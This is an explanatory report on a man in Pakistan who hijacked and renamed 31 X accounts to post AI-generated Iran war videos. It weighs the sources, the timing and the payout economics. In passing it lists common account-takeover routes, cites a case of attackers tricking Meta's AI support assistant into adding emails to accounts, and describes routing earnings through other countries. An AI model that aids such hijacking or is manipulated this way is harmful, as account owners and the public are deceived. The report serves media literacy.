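# The Pakistan-based network that hijacked 31 X accounts to post AI-generated Iran war videos

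## What did X say it had found?

In early March 2026, Nikita Bier, X's head of product, wrote in a post that the company had found a man in Pakistan running 31 accounts that posted AI-generated war videos. Bier said that all 31 had been hacked and that their usernames had been changed on 27 February to "Iran War Monitor" or a variation. Almost everything publicly known about the network comes from that post and a few of his replies to other users.

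The war was less than a week old. The United States and Israel began striking Iran on Saturday 28 February and killed its supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, that day; Iran fired back at Israel and the Gulf states. Fake footage spread from the first weekend. Chopra (2026), reporting for the news agency AFP, described recycled images, video game clips passed off as missile strikes, and AI-made combat scenes, with supporters of both sides posting falsehoods. *AI on the frontlines*, a round-up from the European Broadcasting Union, quotes Shayan Sardarizadeh, a journalist on the BBC's fact-checking team, BBC Verify. He thought by early on 4 March that the war might already hold the record for viral AI fakes in a conflict. His team found examples that together had drawn hundreds of millions of views, though nobody outside X can say what share of that audience the 31 accounts reached.

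Bier often announces X's enforcement from his own account, so a few sentences there were a normal way for X to break this kind of news. He still held the job in July 2026, when he announced another, much larger purge, according to The News International's *X removes 42,000 AI chatbot accounts, wins praise from users* (2026).

His post is easier to follow with some knowledge of how X works. Every account has a username, or handle, which appears after the @ sign. Whoever controls the account can change the handle without affecting the account's followers or age, so a hijacker who renames an old account keeps its audience. X Premium, the paid subscription, gives an account a blue check and, as Silverman and Mantzarlis (2026) note in *Briefing*, extra visibility in other people's timelines. An account also needed Premium to earn money from Creator Revenue Sharing, the programme through which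 X paid users for engagement with their posts. An impression is one display of a post to a user, so a person who scrolls past the same video twice adds two. Community Notes are corrections that users write for other people's posts. X shows a note only when raters who usually disagree with each other find it helpful, so, Silverman and Mantzarlis explain, many accurate notes never appear.

### Bier's claims, one at a time

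NDTV's *X Exposes Pakistan Man Using 31 Accounts To Post AI Videos* gives the fullest set of Bier's remarks, and *X exposes Pakistani operator running 31 accounts*, from the Indian news agency IANS, includes his main post in full. Most of his claims were narrower than the headlines that followed.

Bier said the operator was "in Pakistan", a location that several outlets reported as a nationality. He did not explain how X had located the man. ISD, a research institute that studied other renamed accounts posting about the war, warned that a VPN (software that makes a user appear to be somewhere else) could distort both of the location signals it used. X can presumably see more than ISD could, such as login records, so Bier's statement deserves more weight than an outsider's estimate, although it rests on data that nobody outside X has seen.

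Bier said the man was "managing 31 accounts". ThePrint's *Deluge of AI-generated Iran war videos from Pakistan prompts X to change* (2026) gives the number as "at least 31", but Bier did not qualify the number or say whether X believed it had found all of the man's accounts.

Bier added that "all were hacked" but did not say who hacked them. NDTV's reporter wrote that the man had broken into the accounts himself. That may be right, but Bier's statement would also be true if the man had bought them from the hacker.

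Bier gave the exact day the accounts were renamed but only an approximate version of their new names. No two accounts on X can share a username, so the 31 accounts would have needed 31 different ones, which is presumably why he added "or some derivative". Usernames also can't contain spaces, so he may have been paraphrasing or referring to the display name, the free-form name that X shows next to the username. Anyone searching an archive for the accounts would want to know which he meant.

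Bier described the content only as "AI war videos". He did not say what the videos showed, how many there were, which tool made them or which side they favored. The "pro-Iran" description comes from NDTV. In a reply, Bier said that people who run such accounts want payouts and don't care about the politics. He also mentioned that X had recently caught some "IDF Girl" accounts, named after the Israeli military, that were also run from Pakistan.

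Bier ends the post by claiming that X was "getting much faster at detecting this" and was removing the incentive. The incentive claim refers to a rule on payouts for unlabelled AI war videos that he had announced on 3 March. The claim about faster detection is hard to assess because Bier gave no detection time for this network or any earlier one.

### Tuesday or Wednesday?

Accounts of the disclosure differ by a day. *X exposes Pakistan-based operator spreading AI-generated Iranian war propaganda* (Bulut, 2026) dates the discovery to Tuesday, 3 March, while ThePrint, based in New Delhi, reports that Bier spoke on Wednesday. Time zones are enough to explain the difference.

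Bier posted the payout announcement at 16:40 UTC on 3 March, or 8:40 a.m. in California. X encodes the time of posting in each post's ID number, and exchange4media printed the link containing this one in *X to suspend creator revenue sharing for posting undisclosed AI war videos* (2026).

The post about the network can be dated less precisely. The Express Tribune's *X suspends revenue sharing for undisclosed AI war videos* (2026) embedded it with the date 4 March. Kanchwala's *X Officials Discover Pakistan-Based Operator Behind 31 'Iran War Monitor' Accounts* (2026), an Indian newspaper story stamped 4 pm Indian time that day (2:30 am in California), already quoted it. If the embedded date is in UTC, Bier posted between 4 pm on Tuesday and 2:30 am on Wednesday, Californian time. If it is in Pakistani time, the window opens five hours earlier. Either way, it was already Wednesday in India,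 and most of the window falls on Tuesday in the United States.

| Date | Event | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Fri 27 February | Someone renames the 31 accounts | Bier's post |
| Sat 28 February | The US and Israel begin striking Iran | EBU |
| Mon 2 March, at night (probably) | X finds the operator | Bier's "last night", counted back from Tuesday |
| Tue 3 March, 8:40 am in California | Bier announces the payout rule | ID number of the post |
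| Tue 3 March to early Wed 4 March in California | Bier discloses the network | Date in The Express Tribune, time stamp on Kanchwala's story |
| Fri 6 March | A news agency carries the story | IANS |

On this reading, X caught the operator three or four days after the renaming. This doesn't show how long he had controlled the accounts, because Bier dated only the new names, not the hacking.

The date in the first row can't alone establish whether the man anticipated the war or reacted to it. He is said to have chosen the name "Iran War Monitor" on 27 February, the day before the war began, but Bier gave no time zone. In California, 27 February did not end until 11:30 on Saturday morning in Tehran. If Bier was using Californian time, the man could have renamed the accounts on the morning of the 28th, Iranian time, when the first strikes were already in the news.

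Kanchwala wrote that the discovery of the network prompted X to change its payout rules. But Bier announced the new rule hours before he told anyone about the 31 accounts, and the announcement, which 404 Media (2026) printed in full, doesn't mention them. X may well have found the man on Monday night and had him in mind on Tuesday morning, but that is a guess, and Bier's quoted words neither support nor contradict it.

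### What X left out

The disclosure was a few sentences long, and the gaps in it are large. In the posts that reporters quoted, Bier did not give:

- The names of the accounts, old or new. With a list, researchers could look for archived copies, check the renaming and see what the accounts had posted.
- The original owners, or whether they got their accounts back. None of the reports on the network quotes a victim.
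- Follower counts and views. Thirty-one accounts with a hundred followers each and thirty-one with a hundred thousand would both fit Bier's description.
- A single sample video from the network.
- What the accounts had earned, or whether X had ever paid them at all.
- Who the man was, whether he worked alone, and whether X had reported him to anyone.
- The technical evidence that tied the accounts to one person and put that person in Pakistan.
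- What X then did with the accounts.

Bier's published statements don't cover what X did after finding the 31 hijacked accounts. This is surprising, since reporters generally took the answer for granted. Kanchwala wrote that X had suspended the accounts and cut off their access to payouts, but she didn't quote Bier saying so. She is probably right, because it would be odd for X to find the accounts and leave them running.

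### One post, many stories

Within days, at least ten outlets in India, Pakistan, Israel, Australia and the United States had covered the network, all working from Bier's posts. The IANS story quotes only Bier and has no Pakistani source, although its Islamabad dateline suggests a reporter there. The Australia Today's *X exposes Pakistan-based AI-created Iranian war propaganda, cracks down on fake accounts* attributed the news to "the platform", and Oneindia's *Pakistan-Based User Ran 31 Hacked Accounts Posting AI War Videos* retold it with general background on wartime misinformation. Neither had new evidence about the 31 accounts.

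Some retellings added claims, which readers should treat with the most caution. The clearest case concerns a video that purported to show an attack on Tel Aviv, posted by a user who presented himself as a journalist from northern Gaza. Bier called the video AI-generated. Kanchwala wrote that the account belonged to the Pakistani network. NewsMobile's *X Removes Pakistan-Based Network Spreading AI-Generated War Footage* also said this, and added that investigators had found the network by tracking coordinated posting patterns, but gave no source for either claim. ThePrint treated the Gaza account as a separate case, as did Tress in *X cracks down on AI-generated war footage as Iran misinformation runs rampant* for The Times of Israel. Nothing in the quoted posts links the account to the network. Most likely, Bier wrote about both within a short time and some reporters conflated them. Without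 evidence of a link, the Gaza account should not count as one of the 31.

Bier also described a separate, recent sweep of "IDF Girl" accounts, but another site republished the IANS story as *X Cracks Down on Pakistan-Based AI War Video Network Spreading Misinformation*, with a summary at the top that described the network itself as impersonating "IDF Girl" accounts. Bier had attributed the 31 accounts to one man, but Bulut, in an opinion piece, called them a "massive, coordinated campaign" and placed them in a long argument about Iranian and Pakistani propaganda.

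The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries, lists the network in its public monitor of AI incidents under the title *AI-Generated Fake War Videos Spread via Hacked Accounts on X*. According to the entry's summary, a Pakistani user hacked the accounts and promoted pro-Iran content, the two details that NDTV's reporter had added to Bier's words. The summary is labelled as AI-generated, and the entry carries a disclaimer that it should not be taken as the OECD's official view. Software produced the summary from press reports that were based on Bier's statements, so the entry does not reflect an investigation by the OECD.

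Despite this repetition, the only evidence is still one executive's description of data that only his company holds. Bier was in a good position to know, and it would be strange to invent a claim as specific as 31 accounts renamed on a given day. But X also had an interest in showing that its moderation was improving. The Express Tribune pointed out that the company had drawn heavy criticism for its approach to moderation since Elon Musk bought it in 2022, and Bier used the same post to say that X was getting better at it. It seems reasonable to accept the core of what he wrote and to be much less sure of anything reporters added without citing a source.

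None of the reports includes testimony from an owner who lost an account that week, or an archived page showing an old username and a new one. Either would be enough to confirm Bier's claim independently. The closest outside evidence is ISD's study, which covers different accounts that ISD placed in West Asian countries such as Iraq, Lebanon, Syria and Yemen. The study shows that other people were renaming accounts to pass them off as war news, which makes Bier's claim more plausible but doesn't confirm it.

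The Express Tribune, a Pakistani paper, has so far quoted no police officer or government official on the network, and none of the other outlets has reported an arrest, an investigation or an official reply. There may have been an arrest that only the local press covered, but a report of it would be hard to match to this man because Bier never gave a name or a city.

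## How did the network work, and what did it post?

Bier's post gives only an outline of the operation, in which the network hacked accounts, changed their usernames and posted AI-generated war videos. Researchers have described similar networks from the same war in much more detail, which allows some reasonable guesses about what Bier's post leaves out.

### Taking over the accounts

X hasn't said how the hacker took over the 31 accounts. Attackers commonly get into social media accounts through fake login pages, reused passwords that leaked from another site, or malware that copies the token keeping a browser logged in. They can also trick the platform's account-recovery system. The News International's *Hackers hijacked 20,000 Instagram accounts by tricking Meta's AI chatbot* (2026) describes how attackers got Meta's AI support assistant to add email addresses to accounts they didn't own.

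If the man bought the accounts, he needed no hacking skill, and they could have been stolen months or years before the war. Kanchwala wrote that the accounts were "simultaneously hacked", but Bier didn't say so.

A new account is free to open, but it has no followers, and its recent joining date looks odd for an outlet that is supposed to have been watching a conflict. Renaming a stolen older account avoids both problems.

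In June 2025, during the earlier war between Israel and Iran, the fact-checking site PolitiFact found an X account with a misleadingly old profile that was posing as an Iranian journalist. The profile gave a creation date of October 2023, but PolitiFact found no posts from before 17 June 2025, the day after Israel bombed the Iranian state broadcaster's building. Nothing on the account showed who owned it, so it may not have been hijacked. The owner could have left it unused or deleted the old posts.

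Follower counts may matter less than one would expect. Kanchwala described the 31 as accounts "with established follower counts", though Bier didn't say this. ISD found that the 23 accounts in one pro-Iran network had slightly under a million followers in total, or about 43,000 each, but their posts drew more than 772 million views in the first month of the war, over 770 per follower. ISD attributes this reach to reposts and replies by prominent accounts and to X's "For You" feed, which also shows people posts from accounts they don't follow. Inherited followers probably help most by providing the early likes and replies a post needs before X's software shows it to strangers.

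A hijacker might also inherit a paid subscription or an account that X had already approved for payouts, but Bier mentioned neither possibility. An operator seems more likely to buy a new subscription, because X has in the past temporarily removed the blue check when a subscriber changed username. ISD's figures for a second network, which it calls Verified4War, are consistent with this. All 18 accounts changed their usernames in March 2026, and 82 percent had got their blue checks in February or March. ISD doesn't say whether these accounts were stolen, so the figures indicate how operators prepare renamed accounts, not hijacked accounts in particular.

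Abandoned accounts are safer to steal because their owners are unlikely to notice and complain when the names change. If most of the 31 owners had stopped using X, that would help explain why no report on the network quotes any of them, but this is a guess.

### Choosing a name

Bier said outright that the accounts were renamed, and renaming is very common in comparable networks. In the 23-account network, 80 percent of accounts changed their usernames at least once after the war began, often to look like news outlets from Iran, Russia, China, India or North Korea. The main account in Verified4War, "Times of Iran News", dates from 2021 and has changed its name 69 times. ISD placed 14 of that network's 18 accounts in South or Southeast Asia, though VPNs can disguise locations, so the practice was not confined to the Middle East.

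A reader who saw an account called "Iran War Monitor" would expect frequent updates and no particular allegiance. Journalists use "war monitor" for organisations that log strikes and casualties, such as the Syrian Observatory for Human Rights, and hobbyists who track conflicts from public footage often give their X accounts similar names. Apostolos Pistolas, a political analyst whom Bulut interviewed, said that content from accounts styled this way "looks legitimate at a glance".

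Readers also expect an account that calls itself a monitor to pass on other people's clips, so few will ask who filmed them. Someone who claims to be a reporter in Tel Aviv, by contrast, may have to explain where he was standing when he filmed a missile.

Other accounts used the same kind of name to spread false footage. Weyand (2026), checking misleading war videos for PolitiFact, examined posts from 1 March by "Daily Iran News", "Iran Spectator" and "China Live". On 9 August, an X account called "Iran Mil Updates", which advertised "real-time coverage" of Iran's military in its profile, posted a video that supposedly showed Iran bombing Ben Gurion Airport, near Tel Aviv. Annie Lab, a Hong Kong fact-checking group, concluded that the video was probably AI-generated (*Dated AI video used to falsely claim Iran struck Israeli airport*, 2026). The post had gained more than 2,200 likes and 600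 reposts.

It's less clear why anyone would want 31 accounts with nearly the same name. Kanchwala suggested that a network of seemingly independent accounts can make a fake look corroborated. Some networks do work this way. In both networks ISD studied, more than 80 percent of reposts were of other accounts in the same network. But a reader who saw two "Iran War Monitor" accounts would be more likely to suspect a connection than to treat them as independent sources. The man may simply have wanted 31 chances at a viral post, and spare accounts for when X suspended some. Bier didn't say whether the accounts reposted one another or posted the same clips.

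### Why 27 February?

The renaming date looks suspicious because the man appears to have called his accounts "Iran War Monitor" before the strikes began on 28 February. If Bier was using Californian time, though, the man may have been reacting to the first strikes.

Anyone who followed the news could have done this, with or without advance knowledge of the attack. American forces had been gathering openly in the region. Chopra notes that US envoys were in Geneva discussing a nuclear accord with Iran two days before the attack, so Iran was already a major story and war was one possible outcome. A man looking for the next big topic could reasonably have bet on war. He risked little, because he could rename the accounts again if he was wrong.

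He also had a recent precedent in the June 2025 war, when AI-generated scenes of a destroyed Tel Aviv appeared soon after Iran retaliated, according to EDMO, a European network of fact-checkers and researchers. PolitiFact found that both pro-Israel and pro-Iran accounts shared AI imagery during that war, and quoted Emmanuelle Saliba of the digital forensics company Get Real Labs, who called it the first use of generative AI "at scale during a conflict". Anyone who had seen those clips spread would have known what to post if the fighting resumed. The name might have referred to the 2025 war, since people were already using the phrase "Iran war".

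Some of the fakes from 2025 were older than the war they supposedly showed. Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, traced a video of a wrecked airport that users claimed was in Tel Aviv to an Instagram account that had posted it on 27 May, before Israel attacked Iran on 13 June. People make scenes of destruction because others watch them, and a real war may later give the same scenes a much larger audience.

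Coincidence probably explains some of the timing too. Bier dated one renaming and didn't say it was the first. Someone who keeps renaming accounts to follow the news will occasionally do it the day before a major event. X also had more reason to announce a renaming that fit the war than one that didn't. Chance can't explain the man's choice of words, but if he already expected a war, the exact day isn't very surprising, since a day picked at random from the two weeks before the strikes would be the last one about one time in fourteen.

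For the Pakistan-based network, the public has only one calendar date and a paraphrased name. Timing can be much better evidence than this. *We Say You Want a Revolution* (2025), by the University of Toronto's Citizen Lab, examined an X network that closely synchronised its activity with the June 2025 air strikes on Evin Prison in Tehran and used them to promote regime change. Citizen Lab could compare posts with an attack on a specific building. It also had an initial set of 37 accounts that posted at the same hours, used the same uncommon means of accessing X and had stolen profile pictures.

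The man most likely saw a war coming, remembered what had spread during the last one and got his accounts ready. A tip-off is possible, but the date is very weak evidence of one and doesn't connect him to any government.

### What did the accounts post?

X has not published a list of the network's videos. The only clip publicly linked to the network is the Tel Aviv video from the supposed journalist in northern Gaza. Kanchwala made that link, which is doubtful, in the Free Press Journal, and also reported that Bier said the clip was made with Sora 2, OpenAI's video generator.

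ThePrint doesn't make the link, but it gives the account's username as @Ahm3d_Hamdan. In a Euronews fact-check, *Did you spot these fake videos about the Iran war?*, Paternoster and Schumann (2026) report that X had identified the supposed Gaza journalist "as well as" a user in Pakistan, which suggests two separate finds. All of these reports paraphrase Bier's remark about the Gaza account, so it's unclear whether he linked the two.

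The username is a better reason to doubt the link, because @Ahm3d_Hamdan is not derived from "Iran War Monitor". If Kanchwala is right, the man must have renamed the account a second time within a few days and presented himself as a Gazan reporter. That is possible, but nobody has reported it.

Other accounts could easily be confused with the network's. Tress mentions a second account, also in the name of a Gazan journalist, that posted another fake video of strikes on Tel Aviv. This was probably the account whose post The Jewish Chronicle (2026) reproduced, captioned "Tel Aviv, stripped of illusion, as you have never witnessed it." The user later conceded that the footage appeared to be AI-generated and said he had shared it because it reflected what Gaza had endured. Neither report ties him to Pakistan.

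Kanchwala could be right about Sora 2 even if she was wrong about the account. She is the only one of these reporters to mention the tool, but fact-checkers found signs of Sora in a very similar clip.

Bulut wrote that the 31 accounts posted videos of "fictional Iranian missile strikes against Israel". The article gives no source for this, and it isn't in Bier's quoted words. The claim is plausible because such videos were common that week. 404 Media reported that many of the AI-generated videos on X purported to show Iranian ballistic missiles hitting Israel. Paternoster and Schumann cite NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, which counted more than 21.9 million views of videos and images falsely showing Iran gaining the upper hand.

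But many other kinds of fake were circulating. BBC Verify found an AI-generated video of Dubai's Burj Khalifa skyscraper in flames that had tens of millions of views. Arab News' *AI fakes about Iran-US war swirl on X despite policy crackdown* (2026) lists captured American soldiers and burning US embassies. An operator with 31 accounts and no fixed loyalties might have posted all of these. Bulut's description probably fits some of the network's videos, but it is not a finding about them.

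### A Tel Aviv clip, from its maker to its false caption

Fact-checkers have documented one clip of this kind from its maker to the people it misled, though there is no evidence that any of the 31 accounts posted it. Malashenko (2026), in *Video Does NOT Show Real Bombing Of Tel Aviv In March 2026*, a check for Lead Stories, traced it to two linked accounts on Facebook and Instagram, which had published it on 2 March. Šehović (2026), in *AI Videos and Images Do Not Show Real Scenes From the War*, a check for the Bosnian site Raskrinkavanje, identified the Facebook page as "Vids Booster".

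Both accounts used a caption that seems to have been the prompt, the written instructions given to a video generator. It describes a distant view of the Tel Aviv skyline, faint sirens and a bright streak falling towards the city. It also specifies a slight camera shake as the person filming adjusts the zoom, which would make the clip look like a real phone video. The caption ended with a disclosure that the video was "created with AI" and was for entertainment only.

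On 3 March an X user posted the clip with a new Arabic caption that translates roughly as "Israel is burning now. The afternoon nap flew away." The disclaimer had been in the original caption, so anyone who downloaded the video and posted it elsewhere could drop the disclaimer without editing the video.

The timing also helped make the video believable. That day, Israel's military reported that Iranian strikes had hit central Israel, including Tel Aviv. Anyone who searched for news of an attack would have found that one had really happened, and might have taken this as confirmation of the video.

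Malashenko ran the clip through four AI detectors. Hive Moderation put the probability that it was AI-generated at 98.3 percent and Sightengine at 98 percent, and both suggested Sora as the tool. Illuminarty gave more than 90.7 percent for a single frame, and AI or Not gave 79 percent. Detectors make mistakes, and these results differed by up to about 19 percentage points. The clip also had visible faults. The smoke drifted away from the impact site in separate clumps, and some parked cars were deformed although nothing appeared to have hit them. The strongest evidence is the original caption, because it doesn't depend on anyone's ability to spot a fake.

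The same clip probably appeared elsewhere, in the "stripped of illusion" post, which had four million views, eight thousand reposts and 35,000 likes when The Jewish Chronicle wrote about it. The newspaper pointed to distorted solar panels on the rooftops. Alphonso (2026), in *Video Of Iranian Missiles Bombarding Tel Aviv Is AI-Generated*, a fact-check for the Indian site BOOM, lists distorted solar panels and deformed cars, which suggests that The Jewish Chronicle and Malashenko were looking at the same video. If so, the generator seems to have left out the sirens that the prompt asked for, since Paternoster and Schumann list the absence of sirens among the signs that the widely shared Tel Aviv video was fake.

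The people who shared the "stripped of illusion" video weren't all anonymous. Lax (2026) reports in *‘Tel Aviv Destroyed’* that a former French ambassador to Israel fell for it. Šehović found the clip on the Facebook page of a local news portal, Tutinske novine, where it had 38,000 views by 6 March. That day, another Facebook page posted stills from it and claimed the attack was still going on, four days after the maker had published the video as entertainment. *AI clips, old footage add to Iran war misinformation*, a fact-check by Atkinson (2026) for the Australian news agency AAP, describes an Australian Facebook user who shared a purported screenshot of a similar Tel Aviv video.

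Some people on X tried to check the Tel Aviv video by asking Grok, the platform's built-in chatbot, which often replied that the footage was real. Paternoster and Schumann found that in one reply, Grok wrongly cited Reuters, CNN and Euronews as its sources.

BBC Verify counted more than 300 posts, across several platforms, that featured an AI-generated video of missiles striking Tel Aviv. Because so many unconnected people posted the same footage, sharing a clip with the network is very weak evidence that an account had the same operator.

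### The video tools

Bier didn't name the tool behind the network's videos. Thomas Copeland's article for BBC Verify lists four tools that were popular at the time and can turn a written description into a short video: Google's Veo, OpenAI's Sora, the Chinese app Seedance and the chatbot Grok. Timothy Graham, a digital media researcher at the Queensland University of Technology, told BBC Verify that work that once required professional production now takes minutes.

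AI-generated clips are short, so people who want a longer video have to join several together. In June 2025, PolitiFact noticed that some fake war videos consisted of eight-second pieces, the maximum length Google's Veo 3 could generate at the time. Some had visible watermarks, which users could crop out. The airport video that Annie Lab examined similarly joins five clips in 29 seconds. In one, a truck disappears and a building appears where there was none a few seconds earlier.

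Victoire Rio, who runs the technology policy group What To Fix, told BBC Verify that posting AI-generated content to social media "can now be almost fully automated". That makes it more plausible that one man ran 31 accounts alone, although Bier didn't say how the man did it.

The man may not have generated any videos himself. Bier said only that the accounts were posting them, and many old fakes were available to copy. Lax cites a researcher, Tal Hagin, who on 1 March identified a circulating AI-generated video as one first shared in June 2025. Annie Lab traced its airport video to a Facebook post from 8 March, five months before "Iran Mil Updates" presented it as news.

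## How could fake war videos earn money on X?

X paid users for popular posts through its Creator Revenue Sharing program. It divided a pool of money among participants, based mainly on how often paying subscribers saw their posts. The man in Pakistan would not have needed a sponsor or a customer, only an audience that included those subscribers. In January 2026, X announced in *Creator Updates + $1M Article Contest* that it had more than doubled the pool because Premium subscriptions had grown in 2025. It gave no dollar figure for the pool, as the marketing news site PPC Land noted in *X doubles creator revenue pool and offers $1M for top article*.

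The announcement also changed how X calculated payouts. In 2024, creators received a share of the revenue from ads that subscribers saw among the replies to their posts, according to *Ads Revenue Sharing*, an older X help page. From January 2026, X based payouts on "Verified Home Timeline impressions", the number of times a post appeared in the home feeds of Premium subscribers. PPC Land reported that replies stopped earning money.

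A fake missile video with a million views would earn money only from the views by X's paying subscribers. According to X's announcement, those views counted only when the video appeared in a subscriber's home feed, not when the subscriber found it through a search or on the account's own page. Views by subscribers on more expensive tiers counted for more, and X might give extra weight to some formats, such as long articles. X didn't publish the weights, and its help page is a little vaguer than the announcement, listing home-feed views as one factor among several.

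The payment formula that X described did not depend on whether a post was true. A subscriber who saw the video and thought it ridiculous added as much to the payout as one who believed it. Bier's rule of 3 March changed this only for unlabelled AI war videos.

### Who could join?

ThePrint listed the main entry conditions when it covered the network, and the company's own help page, X's *Creator Revenue Sharing*, confirms them. The latest version of that page dates from the programme's last weeks, in August or September 2026. But a web developer's guide from 2 March, *What are the requirements for monetization on X (Twitter)?* (2026), gives the same conditions, so they held on about the day X found the man. An account needed:

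- An active Premium subscription or one of the business equivalents. The cheapest tier, Basic, didn't qualify.
- At least five million organic impressions in the previous three months. "Organic" excludes views that the user bought as advertising.
- At least 500 followers who were themselves paying subscribers.
- A location in a country that X supported.
- A record of following X's rules.

A user who met these conditions still had to apply, connect an account with the payment company Stripe and pass Stripe's identity check before being paid. X began asking participants for a government ID and a selfie in 2024, Social Media Today reported. The programme's terms, which X also published in French as *Conditions du partage des revenus des créateurs* (2025), required participants to be at least 18 and excluded anyone in Iran and anyone who worked for a government institution.

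X counted views by anyone toward the five million impressions an account needed to qualify, but it based payment on views by subscribers. An account viewed almost entirely by non-subscribers could therefore qualify and still earn almost nothing.

The 500 paying followers may have been the harder condition for a new account to meet. Citing a stock market filing by SpaceX, which now owns X, Social Media Today reported that X had about 4.4 million Premium and Premium+ subscribers among its 550 million users in March 2026, or 0.8 percent. If an account's followers were a typical mix, it would need about 62,500 of them to have 500 who paid. The real number is probably lower, since people who pay for X presumably use it more and follow more accounts, but it's still a lot to build from nothing in a few days. A stolen account might already have had 500 paying followers, whereas 31 new accounts that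 all bought Premium and followed one another would have gained only 30 each.

X doesn't publish a list of participants in its payment program, or their number, so outsiders can't see which accounts it had accepted. 404 Media said one account that posted a fake video of missiles landing near the Dome of the Rock in Jerusalem had a blue check and was eligible for a payout. The blue check is public, but it shows at most that an account met the subscription condition.

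### What were the views worth?

Digital media researcher Timothy Graham estimated for BBC Verify that X could pay about "eight to 12 dollars per million verified user impressions". The article doesn't explain how he arrived at this range. X publishes no rates and didn't answer BBC Verify's questions about the programme.

If Graham relied on payouts from before January, when X doubled the pool, the true rate might have been closer to twice as high. The estimate could instead be too high, because "verified user impressions" could include views outside the home feed, which X apparently no longer paid for. The rate also varies because payouts come from a shared pool. If everyone on X scrolls more because a war has started, the same money is spread over more views, and the rate falls unless X adds to the pool.

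The range is low compared with other online work. In *The system that pays everyone but us* (2026), Pakistani digital strategist Farhad Ahmed Jarral complains that a well-known podcast earned $359.40 from eleven million views. That is about $33 per million, counting all views and not only those by subscribers.

If each of the 31 accounts drew five million verified impressions, the network would have 155 million in total and earn $1,240 to $1,860 at Graham's rates. Five million is a generous assumption, taken from the entry threshold, which counts all views. At the same rates, earning $1,500 would take roughly 125 to 188 million verified impressions.

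155 million is a very large number of subscriber views, about 35 for each of the 4.4 million subscribers worldwide in the SpaceX filing. It seems more realistic to treat 155 million as the network's total views and assume that only some came from subscribers.

X lists Premium from $8 a month on the web, although prices vary by country. At that price, 31 subscriptions cost $248 a month. The table assumes 155 million total views, all in the home feed, and one month of fees.

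| Share of views from subscribers | Verified impressions | Earnings before fees | After $248 in fees | Earnings per account before fees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 155 million | $1,240 to $1,860 | $992 to $1,612 | $40 to $60 |
| 25% | 38.75 million | $310 to $465 | $62 to $217 | $10 to $15 |
| 10% | 15.5 million | $124 to $186 | Loss of $62 to $124 | $4 to $6 |
| 0.8% | 1.24 million | $10 to $15 | Loss of $233 to $238 | $0.32 to $0.48 |

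The last row shows what the network would earn if subscribers saw its posts no more often than other users did. That estimate is probably too low, again because subscribers are likely to be heavy users. Nobody outside X knows which row is right for this network, or whether its real audience is close to 155 million.

To cover the fees, the 31 accounts would need about 21 to 31 million verified impressions a month, or 13 to 20 percent of the assumed total. If the 155 million views came over three months instead of one, the fees would triple to $744, and only the top row would still show a profit. The network would pay less if it were charged local prices or if the original owners had already paid for subscriptions.

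Spreading the views over so many accounts also made the money harder to collect. On 2 March the minimum payout was $10, according to *What are the requirements for monetization on X (Twitter)?*, and X carried smaller balances over to the next payment. X's terms didn't let users transfer earnings between accounts. In the 10 percent row, no account would have earned enough to be paid straight away. The programme's final rules set the minimum at $30, which would have delayed payments in the 25 percent row as well.

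A careful operator would have paid for Premium on only one or two accounts and used the rest to repost their videos. A repost displays the original post, so the views should go to the account that first posted it. That would cut the fees to $8 or $16 and require one or two applications. Bier didn't say the man had tried to enrol all 31 accounts, so he may have spent far less than $248.

Even a small payout can be worth having in Pakistan. The Pakistan Bureau of Statistics' *Labour Force Survey 2024-25* (2025) puts the average monthly wage of paid employees at 39,042 rupees. Jarral equates his $359.40 with roughly 100,000 rupees. At that rate, about 278 rupees to the dollar, the average wage is about $140 a month. This is good enough only for a rough comparison, because the survey's wage figure covers only employees, who are 43.5 percent of Pakistan's workers, and predates the war by at least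 eight months.

In the top row of the table, the network's earnings before fees equal about nine to thirteen months of that wage. In the 25 percent row, earnings after fees equal between two weeks and a month and a half of pay. In the 10 percent row, the man would have earned more from almost any job. Earnings depend so heavily on the share of views from subscribers that the total view count is a poor guide to what an operator made. Even the 772 million views that ISD counted for its 23-account network would have been worth only about $620 to $930 if a tenth came from subscribers.

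Graham also told BBC Verify that, for accounts already in the programme, "viral AI-generated content is basically a money printer". But his own estimate implies that a million subscriber views, which very few posts ever get, would earn only about two days of average Pakistani pay. The phrase better fits someone who had been in the programme for months, paid for one subscription and posted fakes about every big story. That person would spend very little on each video, so most could fail without much loss.

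### How would a hijacker collect?

X has not said that it paid any of the 31 accounts or that any had joined the programme. Given the timing and the man's nationality and identity, it's hard to see how he could have collected the money.

X found the man three or four days after he renamed the accounts, and it paid participants every two weeks. Its help page lists 14 and 28 August among the programme's last regular paydays. Counting back in fortnights gives paydays on 27 February and 13 March. If X kept to that schedule all year, he renamed the accounts on a payday, probably by coincidence, and X found him well before the next one. In that case, he hadn't yet received any money for war videos posted under the new names, and X's terms allowed it to withhold any earnings from them.

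Pakistan was also missing from X's list of countries where its payment company could send money, both on the 2024 help page and when the programme closed. India, Bangladesh and Sri Lanka were listed both times. Jarral writes that the programme was "structurally closed to every Pakistan-based account" because X paid only through Stripe, which doesn't operate in Pakistan.

However, in *Expands cross-border payout destinations to 12 additional countries* (2026), a notice to developers, Stripe added Pakistani bank accounts to the places where some of its business customers could send money. This was a preview release dated 25 February, and X had already listed ten of the other eleven countries by 2024. So Stripe may have been able to send money to Pakistan, at least on trial, but that wouldn't have helped the man if X still didn't offer payouts there.

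People sometimes get around such lists. Jarral describes a Pakistani news channel that routed its Facebook earnings through an account registered in the United Arab Emirates, because Meta no longer accepted Pakistani bank accounts. Meta's fraud systems then flagged the arrangement, and the channel was still waiting for more than $59,000. The Emirates were also on X's list, so a Pakistani user with a relative or business partner there might have tried the same thing, though it would be risky for someone using stolen accounts.

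There are several ways to make sense of the scheme despite these obstacles, and nobody has confirmed any of them.

Some of the accounts may have joined the programme before the man got them. According to *What are the requirements for monetization on X (Twitter)?*, an account that X had approved went on earning even if it later fell below the entry thresholds, so a hijacker could have skipped the wait for five million impressions. But the earnings would have gone to the original owner's Stripe account. An owner whom X had been paying would also have had good reason to complain about the theft, and no such complaint has come to light.

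To receive that money himself, the man would have had to replace the payout details. X's terms required each participant to have an account with the payment company, Stripe, which could ask for proof of identity or residence. X's published rules don't cover what happened if someone logged in to an approved account and connected a different Stripe account. He might have faced a new check, and would then have needed a willing person in a supported country or somebody else's documents. Changing the payout details on 31 accounts would have been conspicuous, because the terms let X look at activity and transactions in participants' Stripe accounts. X could also recover money it had already paid out.

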